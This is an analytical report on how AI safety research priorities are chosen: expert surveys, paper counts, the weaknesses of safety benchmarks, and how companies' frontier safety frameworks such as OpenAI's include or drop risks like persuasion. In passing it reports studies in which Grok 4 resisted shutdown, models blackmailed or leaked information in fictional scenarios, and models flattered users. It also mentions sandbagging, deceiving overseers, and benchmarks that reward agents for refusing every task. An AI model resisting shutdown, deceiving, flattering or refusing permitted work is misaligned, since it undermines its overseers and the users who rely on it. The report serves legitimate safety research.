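| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
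| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside a model | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The tractability question is about what an extra sum of money would achieve, so the answers already reflect how much others are spending. It therefore covers both tractability and neglectedness, which makes the promise score a crude version of the full importance, tractability and neglectedness formula, since agreement scores aren't quantities. Someone who strongly agrees that an area matters may think it matters slightly more than an area they scored 4, or a thousand times more.

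Few people rated each area, so a single score can change the exact ranks. The top area would have dropped to third if one of the three people who gave it a 5 for importance had given it a 4. The general pattern is more reliable. Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while theoretical work on machine learning came last. Every area in the survey's category on interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30. Some security work, such as controlling access to models, scored high on importance (4.75) but low on tractability (2.75), apparently because the raters thought $10 million was too little to make a difference.

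This survey and the count of conference papers both classify research, so they are easier to compare with each other than papers are with harms. Silva and Oduro found 761 papers on interpretability and 11 that test for dangerous capabilities, nearly the reverse of the raters' priorities. But much evaluation work appears outside conferences, and the raters saw some value in interpretability, ranking work to check and apply its methods 13th, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Work on interactions between AI systems is more likely to be neglected, because the raters thought it promising and both the conference count and the wider survey of preprints found little of it.

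The survey's ranking omits much of AI ethics. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas for lack of ratings, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. One of these was research on preventing AI from concentrating power. Most of the respondents who described their background worked in machine learning or computer science, and the survey left out governance research by design. The missing ratings therefore reflect who replied, and a funder who took the ranking as complete would wrongly conclude that these areas had scored poorly.

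### Dividing papers by risk

A simple measure of neglect divides the number of papers on a risk by the chance that the risk leads to catastrophe. The example below applies it to four risks from the Delphi study, using Silva and Oduro's paper count for 2020 to 2025 and the business-as-usual probabilities. The two sources use different categories, so matching papers to risks takes judgement. A narrow match includes only the categories closest to the risk, and a wide match adds others that are plausibly relevant.

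- **Dangerous capabilities:** the narrow match is the 11 papers that test for them. The wide match adds biological risk, deception, control, red-teaming and safeguards, for a total of 574.
- **AI misalignment:** the narrow match is deception, control and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave), with 19 papers. Adding alignment training, scalable oversight and interpretability brings the total to 1,291.
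- **Power centralization:** no category in either field names it, so the narrow match is zero. The wide match is an ethics group called "participation and power", whose 194 papers cover community-centred design, the labour behind AI data, and perspectives from the Global South.
- **False information:** the narrow match is 187 ethics papers on misinformation and public discourse. The wide match adds 91 safety papers that test models for harmful or untrustworthy outputs, for a total of 278.

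| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | Papers per percentage point, narrow match | Papers per percentage point, wide match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 0.5 | 27 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 1.1 | 76 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 0 | 11 |
| False information | 12.8% | 15 | 22 |

On the narrow match, false information receives about 29 times as many papers per point as dangerous capabilities, but on the wide match it receives slightly fewer. Misalignment rises from 1.1 papers per point on the narrow match to 76 on the wide one. It therefore has either very few papers per point or the most of the four, depending on whether one thinks that interpretability and alignment training help to prevent it. Researchers disagree about that, so these figures can't settle whether misalignment is neglected. Even the wide match for false information probably misses many papers,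 since work on getting models to state facts correctly may be counted under reliability or general machine learning, and the count doesn't divide either category by subject.

Changing the risk estimate affects the ratios much less. Over the 95% interval of the estimate for power centralization, the wide match gives 8 to 16 papers per point. Using the probabilities that assume mitigations raises the wide ratios to 48 for dangerous capabilities, 143 for misalignment and 18 for power centralization, but their order stays the same. Average severity on the five-point scale is a poor substitute for probability. It is 3.49 for dangerous capabilities and 3.44 for false information, so dividing by it barely changes how their paper counts compare.

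Shares of papers can also mislead when they are calculated from different totals. The 11 papers on dangerous capabilities are 0.5% of safety papers, and the 187 on misinformation are 4.4% of ethics papers, so the shares differ ninefold. As shares of the same total, they would differ seventeenfold. Mixing figures from different studies causes a similar problem. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, while Silva and Oduro counted 69,290 from ten. Dividing Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers by the larger total would cut safety's share from 3.1% to 2.1%, although nobody had searched the extra papers using the same definition.

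### From a low ratio to a claim of neglect

Power centralization has the lowest ratio of the four on both matches. It is also the hardest to turn into advice for a researcher, because more research would not always reduce a severe risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts which remedies would work or how hard each risk is to reduce. The drop between the two scenarios, which is 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and 7 for power centralization, is not a reliable substitute. Saeri and colleagues note that a drop could also be larger because mitigations are already under way or because a risk that starts higher has further to fall. The scenario also concerns what governments and companies do, which may need no new research.

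The experts thought, for example, that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, to 7%. The obvious measures are regulation and agreements between competitors, and another machine-learning conference paper might contribute very little to either. Saeri and colleagues similarly attribute the persistence of power centralization to market structure, which they see as a matter for competition policy and labour protections more than for developers' safety teams. Some critics argue that incentives, rather than missing research, are the main obstacle to reducing AI risk in general.

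The choice of experts could also bias a comparison. The organisers found some through a public form on which people nominated themselves, and worried people may be more likely to volunteer. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. If all the experts were equally alarmist, every probability would be too high by a similar factor and the comparison between risks would still be valid. Unequal alarm is a bigger problem, because different specialists rated each risk. The low severity score for relying too much on AI suggests that self-interest doesn't always push ratings up. But nobody can tell from the averages how much two risks' ratings differ because different people rated them.

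Experts who study power centralization think it could be catastrophic, and the wider panel ranked it second among their concerns, but researchers at the main AI conferences have published so little on it that it has no category of its own. This doesn't show that scholars in general neglect it, because economists, lawyers and political scientists probably publish most of their work on concentrated power in journals that the count does not cover. Those journals would need to be searched too. The evidence also doesn't establish that AI researchers should study the risk, which would require some account of what they could contribute.

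## How ease of measurement decides what is studied

Researchers can measure how often chatbots state falsehoods by writing a few hundred questions with known answers, and they can rank twenty models this way within days. They can't do the same for power centralization, which happens in markets and institutions over years. This probably explains part of the difference in paper counts between the two topics. Ease of measurement has this effect through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

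### From a risk to a published score

Building a benchmark requires turning a risk into tasks that a program, another model or a person with a marking scheme can grade. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents, models that can use tools and take actions. One of them, AgentHarm, tests for misuse by giving an agent 110 harmful tasks, such as committing fraud, to attempt with simulated tools.

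The benchmarks then reduce the attempts to a number, and 28 of the 40 use fixed rules to do the grading. Only five have agents use real tools in sealed-off software or on live systems, and nearly all the rest run in simpler simulated settings. These choices keep the tests cheap and repeatable but make them less realistic.

Numerical results also make a paper easier to write and to judge, because a researcher can report how many points a new method gained over the old one. About 94% of safety papers at the main conferences use automated metrics. The next team can reuse the same benchmark with little extra work. A team that picks an untested risk has to invent a test and persuade reviewers that it measures something real before it has any results. Risks can therefore go unstudied without anyone deciding that they are unimportant.

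Li and colleagues describe a risk that seems to have been neglected because it is hard to measure. When an agent's session grows too long for its working memory, the agent summarises the older part and can lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting". In real incidents, agents have then taken destructive actions, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests for this. Six benchmarks do cover attacks on an agent's memory, probably because planted text gives a test designer a clear measure of success, while a lost instruction may take a very long session to produce.

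*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the European Union's code of practice expects developers to assess. About 105,000 concerned a tendency to make things up, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

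This finding is less alarming than it sounds, because four of the six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and their designers never meant them to detect a loss of control. Li and colleagues list an 86-task benchmark for self-replication and another for resistance to shutdown. So tests for some of these dangers exist, but they aren't among the benchmarks that developers quote most often.

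It is harder to show that a lack of tests causes a lack of research, because popular subjects also attract test designers. The best causal evidence is still the genetics study of the streetlight effect, which concerned a different field. AI safety also has a counterexample. Nine of Li's 40 benchmarks cover risks from several interacting agents, more than cover any other risk, yet conferences have published few papers on the subject.

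### What 210 safety benchmarks test

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks from conferences and preprints. It uses Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of safety, so tests for bias and privacy count. It sorts the benchmarks by whether safety testers are aware of the risk and whether anyone understands it well enough to have evidence of how it occurs. Risk managers call this scheme the Rumsfeld matrix, after the American defense secretary who spoke of "known unknowns".

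| Kind of risk | Are testers aware of it? | Does anyone understand it? | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Yes | 170 | ToxiGen measures toxic output with a set list of prompts |
| Anticipated | Yes | No | 33 | JADE searches for new ways past a model's safeguards |
| Documented but ignored | No | Yes | 5 | CARNOVEL tests how systems cope with data unlike their training data |
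| Unforeseen | No | No | 2 | LLMArena lets several models interact, which exposed herding |

Ethan Perez and colleagues built the other benchmark for unforeseen risks by having a language model write the test questions. They found tendencies they had not been looking for, such as models telling users what they want to hear.

Known risks account for 81% of the benchmarks. This is partly because a test item needs a right answer and its writer has to know roughly what failure looks like. Finding unforeseen risks mostly requires other methods, such as open-ended testing. The imbalance matters if developers or governments treat good scores as evidence that a model is safe in general.

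The smaller numbers are less reliable. Yu and colleagues searched for benchmarks using words such as "safety", "bias" and "adversarial", but not "robustness" or "distribution shift" (the technical name for what CARNOVEL tests), so they may have missed other benchmarks for documented risks. They also stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer showed new patterns, which is a reasonable way to find common practices but a poor way to count rare ones. They describe their counts as indicative.

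Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) explicitly state which risks they leave out. Readers of the others have to work out what is missing themselves, and many of these exclusions are large. For example, 143 benchmarks give the model a single message and grade a single reply, so they can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation.

### What a pass rate leaves out

For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of items that a model passes or fails. HarmBench, for example, reports a single success rate for attacks on a model across several kinds of harm, so helping someone infringe copyright can count as much as helping someone make a chemical weapon. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or published policies. The other 22 rely on the judgement of their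 designers or a language model, or give no reason.

A pass rate also leaves out how often a situation arises in real use. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a benchmark that a model turns down. For prevalence, they used WildChat, a collection of about a million logged exchanges with ChatGPT. This is the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024:

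| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 1,150 |

I corrected the last two rows here because those in the paper's main table don't follow from the formula. That table gives violence a refusal rate of 0.806 and a calibrated frequency of 0.0115, but (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is 0.0015. It gives sexual content a refusal rate of 0.848 and a calibrated frequency of 0.0012, but (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is 0.0090. The paper's appendix reverses the two refusal rates, and the formula works with those values. The main table apparently swaps the two categories' refusal rates and calibrated frequencies but not their prevalences. This affects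 the conclusion because it makes violence the most common exposure, when sexual content is about ten times more common.

The calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about a thousand, although the refusal rates range only from 81% to 98%. The formula assumes that real requests in a category resemble the benchmark's, but many are probably milder. It also measures only frequency, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than many pieces of sexual content. It can be misleading for rare disasters, because if nobody in the logs has asked for help with a pandemic weapon, the prevalence and the calibrated frequency are both zero, however dangerous the model is.

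To include severity, Yu and colleagues multiply the expected number of failures by the cost of each. Their example is a platform with 1,000 daily users and about 3.65 million queries a year. If 1% of queries are attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and 0.6% of those attempts result in copyright infringement, there are 219 infringements a year. If 0.2% of those lead to legal action, at a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round to powers of ten and get $10,000. They had no figure for the share of these attempts that concern copyright, so they counted all of them, which probably makes the estimate too high.

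The number of people using a model can matter more to its potential harm than its score. In a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because they put the share of teenagers using ChatGPT at 59% and the share using Claude at 3%.

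### Goodhart's law

A benchmark that measures a risk well at first may stop doing so once people try to score highly on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse when officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later turned this into a general rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A benchmark score becomes unreliable in this way when developers train on data that contains the test items, report only their best results, or tune a model to please the people who rate it.

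*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways a measure can fail. Refusal rates can illustrate all four. In the regressional case, the model with the highest score is partly lucky, so its true quality is lower than its score suggests. In the extremal case, a link that holds over the normal range breaks down at the extreme. Refusing more harmful requests is usually safer, but a model that refuses everything will also turn away someone asking about a drug overdose. In the causal case, a developer raises the score without making the model safer, for instance by blocking certain words. In the adversarial case, someone who knows the scoring rule deliberately games it.

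The harm from using a measure as a target depends on the size of the measure's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes mathematical results on the discrepancy between a true goal and a measured score. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies, selecting for ever higher scores still helps. As extreme discrepancies become more common, selecting for high scores becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores come mostly from error. A leaderboard is therefore most misleading at the top if a few entrants can greatly raise their scores by gaming it.

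Some benchmarks can be gamed without skill. In R-Judge, a model labels 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that this score beats those of five of the 21 models they tested. Many other tests have a similar weakness. According to Li and colleagues, 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refuses every task would do very well on them.

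### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety score can also rise because models are getting better in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means that the more capable a model is, the worse it scores on safety.

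| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
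| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The top four safety benchmarks behaved like further tests of general capability, which had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of the safety benchmarks track capability closely. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary progress as progress on safety. People can do this for public relations or to win grants, but they can also do it innocently, by assuming that anything a safety team publishes is safety research.

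The choice of metric can decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of over 0.95 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score may still be fair for comparing two training methods on the same model, and it misleads mainly in comparisons between different models.

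A property with a high correlation can still be important, since users benefit when a model avoids misconceptions, even if it does so because it knows more. Ren and colleagues infer that such problems will probably shrink without special effort, so safety researchers should concentrate on those that persist or get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy and knowledge of weapons. This is useful advice for finding neglected work, and it suggests that the volume of safety research overstates the effort on problems that progress won't solve. They also conclude that theoretical work on alignment is a counterproductive guide to research, but this goes beyond their data, because correlations between existing tests can't show whether theorists are right about dangers that no test covers.

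Later work on agents has found a less consistent pattern. Wang and colleagues compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on a test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 on R-Judge, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless. More knowledgeable models were also more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, although this relationship was much weaker in a larger set of 40. Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety varied by developer, which suggests that safety depends on more than capability.

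Low capability can also make a model look safe. AgentHarm counts it in a model's favour when the model tries to do something harmful and fails. The model that scored as safest, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and had nearly the lowest result on a science test, so it may have been unable to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks, they found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models alike (a concordance of 0.10, where 1 is full agreement). This doesn't discredit any of the benchmarks, because they measure different behaviours, but a buyer who relied on one score as a measure of "safety" could choose a different model depending on the test.

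### The case for benchmarks

A fixed test lets separate research groups compare models on the same terms. Critics rely on this too. Ren and Wang could detect these faults only because they had scores from many models on identical items. Yu and colleagues credit benchmarks with revealing vulnerabilities and helping the field develop. Some scores also predict results on other tests. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of attacks. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so the result supports reading the score narrowly, as a measure of that willingness, which is often what a developer needs.

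Researchers can fill gaps in benchmarks quickly once they recognise them. Li and colleagues found two agent safety benchmarks from 2023 and 40 by March 2026. All six that focus on autonomy and loss of control date from 2025 or 2026. For one of these, researchers made more than 100,000 attempts to shut down 13 models, and Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials. This gave researchers a figure to debate on a question they had mostly speculated about. Missing tests may therefore delay research on some risks without preventing it.

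Easy measurement also has advantages. ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools that an agent uses, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real test environment. Human reviewers judged that 69% of the failures it found could happen in reality. A false alarm rate of about 31% may be acceptable for a first check, provided that people examine the results.

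Testing for known failures is also valuable because they keep happening. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. They also call for benchmarks that better reflect reliability in real use and for fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release. These measures would improve the testing of individual models but would do little about power centralization, because nobody can observe it by testing a model before release.

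## How companies choose which risks to manage and study

AI developers run many of their pre-release tests because of policies they wrote themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. The first appeared in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the twelve frameworks published after the summit and notes that lawmakers increasingly build them into reporting requirements. Governments are therefore starting to use each company's own list of risks to hold it to account.

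### How a risk gets onto the list

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the usual method, threat modelling. Analysts may start from a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and ask how an AI model could help cause it. Or they may start from something a model can do and ask how people could misuse it. They consult specialists, forecast when models will acquire the relevant abilities and sometimes act out a scenario. They then map a chain of steps that identifies who would cause the harm, which tasks they would need help with, and what a model would have to be able to do. The company turns that ability into a threshold, and engineers build tests to show when a model is close to it. This method works well for threats such as a terrorist trying to make a virus, but badly for harm that nobody intends and that has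 no final step.

Companies then decide which of these scenarios deserve a place in the framework. The clearest published rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
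- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

A risk must meet all five of these conditions. In April 2025 three areas did: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI put five others in "research categories", for which it works on threat models and tests but sets no formal thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

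Putting a risk on the tracked list can greatly affect how a company develops its models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks. Partly because of this evidence and partly because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The company has not committed to similar measures for risks it doesn't track.

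### Persuasion in OpenAI's documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Strong persuasion is normally rare and takes a lot of human effort, but OpenAI worried that a model could produce any persuasive content within its ability at almost no cost.

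OpenAI rated persuasion on the same four levels as the other risks. A model was at "medium" if its content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. At "high", it would match someone able to change opinion across a country and could dramatically affect elections. At "critical", it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. The company would not release a model still rated "high" after safeguards, and would stop developing one still rated "critical".

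In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It said the framework covered risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The severity threshold hardly changed, though. The 2023 version already required hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or death or severe harm to "many individuals". The 2025 version kept the dollar figure and changed "many individuals" to thousands. The bigger change was the set of five conditions for inclusion, and OpenAI didn't say which of them persuasion failed.

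Persuasion seems likely to have failed two of OpenAI's criteria. A propaganda campaign usually works over months, and opponents can answer it, so its harm is neither instantaneous nor clearly beyond remedy. The definition of severity also fits persuasion poorly, because it counts casualties and dollars, and someone could steal an election without causing many casualties or much financial loss. If persuasion failed on severity, it failed because of how OpenAI measured harm, and we can infer little from that about how bad the harm would be.

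OpenAI kept parts of the old category under other names. In 2023 it listed its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under persuasion. In 2025 it put deceiving the people who oversee a model under a research category called "undermining safeguards", and social engineering under "long-range autonomy". The part it dropped mainly concerned its models' influence on the public.

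OpenAI chose to handle that influence through other policies. It cited its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of misuse, and its continuing studies of how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. It argued that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole, and pointed to its work on labelling where digital content comes from.

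According to Fortune (2025), several people praised OpenAI for publishing a clearer framework when no law required it, while others criticised it for dropping persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepted that society would have to deal with part of the problem but argued that this didn't excuse the company, because its own description of the "critical" level had been so alarming. The critique also objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category. OpenAI's stated reason doesn't answer this objection, because research categories exist for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm without meeting the criteria.

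In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reintroduced persuasion as a risk, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The EU code probably explains the return of this risk, since it lists the same four risks that OpenAI's framework covers.

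| OpenAI document | Scale of harm it concerns | Place of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or death or severe harm to many people | Tracked, with four risk levels that could block release or development |
| April 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or death or grave injury of thousands | Outside the framework, left to usage policies and investigations |
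| May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from one incident | Named as a systemic risk, with no risk levels |

Manipulation's return was only partial. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still at an early stage in working out how to assess the risk. It also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, but people can at least dispute those. OpenAI thinks that watching for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand, which is close to what it was already doing in 2025. The rules made the company name the risk to regulators, but they seem to have changed its handling of the risk much less. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation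 of its approach, so manipulation was still missing from the company's own list of risks.

### Maynard's filters and the safety differential

The persuasion case opens Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), published on his website Future of Being Human. Maynard, an academic who works on risk, compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Because these documents carry dates and remain in archives, anyone can trace how each company's list changed. (His paper grew out of a draft by Claude Fable 5, a model made by one of the four companies, although he spent three days rewriting it himself.)

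Maynard calls a risk an orphan if it matters but no organisation takes responsibility for managing it. Persuasion after April 2025 loosely fits this description. Maynard acknowledges that OpenAI still had people working on it, but the company had published no thresholds, no binding commitments to respond, and no running record of policy changes, so outsiders had no way to judge whether it was doing enough.

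He argues that four filters determine which risks companies include in their own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI's documents contain an example of each.

A company can drop its thresholds for a risk because its testers can't get the evidence they need, however severe the risk is. OpenAI tracked nuclear risk in 2023 but demoted it to a research category in 2025. Its main reason was that much of the knowledge needed to build a weapon is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

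A severity criterion excludes any harm below the company's floor. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, an event that killed 500 people and cost $20 billion would not count. The floor in the 2026 document is far lower but applies to single incidents, so it can miss harm spread over many small ones. If unconnected fraudsters used a model to take $500 each from ten million people, the victims would lose $5 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the $1 billion floor.

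Auditability means that someone can check afterwards whether the company did its job. When a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI's staff must write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, which leaves a written record. The company's investigations of influence operations may be just as thorough, but there is no published standard to check them against. Even for tracked risks, the record is partly private, because OpenAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property.

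The clearest sign that companies consider the competitive disadvantage of safeguards is a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds similar provisions in several companies' frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage, while a standard that moves with the market could let risk rise over time.

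The evidence is stronger for some of these filters than for others. OpenAI lists measurability and severity among its criteria, so there is little doubt that they exclude risks. Auditability and competitive cost are inferred from which risks companies still track. The clause about rivals, for example, governs how strongly OpenAI protects against a risk it already tracks, and nothing in the documents shows that competition led it to drop persuasion. A commercial motive is possible, since a cap on persuasiveness might make it harder to sell models for marketing or coaching, but that is a guess.

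Maynard also coins the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks that a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it. For OpenAI in May 2026, the risks that only regulators had selected were mainly manipulation and disasters too small to meet the company's own definition of severe harm. However, OpenAI says that its framework sometimes goes further than the law and does not depend on the legal thresholds for the computing power used in training.

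The differential helps find risks that a company would rather not commit to managing, but it can't reveal risks that companies and regulators both leave out. For example, the 272 experts in the Delphi study ranked power centralization second among their concerns, but it is on neither of OpenAI's lists. Many orphan risks could therefore remain even if the differential were zero.

### The companies' case for short lists

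The Frontier Model Forum defends the frameworks' narrow scope, saying they are most valuable for risks with four features: a frontier model increases the danger beyond what existing tools pose, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. Most AI risks lack at least one of these features. The Forum says that many developers have broader policies for the other risks, and that the frameworks add scrutiny where ordinary risk management may fail.

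There is a good argument for limiting frameworks to severe risks with clear thresholds. The strictest measure in a framework is to stop developing a model, and a company will only follow that rule if it can tell when it applies. A vague threshold for "harm to public debate" would be triggered either constantly or never. Other industries also separate dangers that need exceptional precautions from those they manage routinely, and the British government's register of national risks reserves its top category for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. OpenAI similarly justifies its high bar by saying that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

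The Forum also notes that states already broadly agree on the danger of weapons of mass destruction, which some international law governs, whereas views of other AI risks may depend on culture. That makes a common standard easier to reach for weapons than for political persuasion, where governments can disagree about whether a message is manipulation or ordinary campaign advertising.

This reasoning justifies short lists of risks in frameworks, but it doesn't show that the broader policies work. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, it could have published a separate standard for it, with its own tests and a review date. Without something like that, outsiders have to take on trust that other policies cover the risk.

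Agreement between companies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they read each other's frameworks. Every member of the Forum covers at least two of the same three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. OpenAI, for example, says that Meta's framework partly informed its own five criteria. Some companies look for risks they have missed, for instance by studying how people use their models after release. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for new categories. But the Forum recommends using the same four features to decide whether a newly found risk belongs in a framework, so a harm that builds up slowly would fail that check however it was found.

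### What companies publish research on

Frameworks govern testing and safeguards, but companies also decide what their researchers study and publish. In 2024, Oscar Delaney and colleagues made an early attempt to map those choices. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Because companies might have kept some research private, they also considered how much incentive companies had to pursue each kind of research.

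They identified three areas that had few or no papers and where they didn't expect the incentives to grow much. These were model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave), the safety of several interacting AI systems, and safety by design, which aims to build systems that are safe from the start. They thought progress in these areas might be slow unless governments, philanthropists or universities funded the work. Their paper counts are now out of date, but the method is still useful because a forecast based on incentives doesn't require knowing what goes on inside a company.

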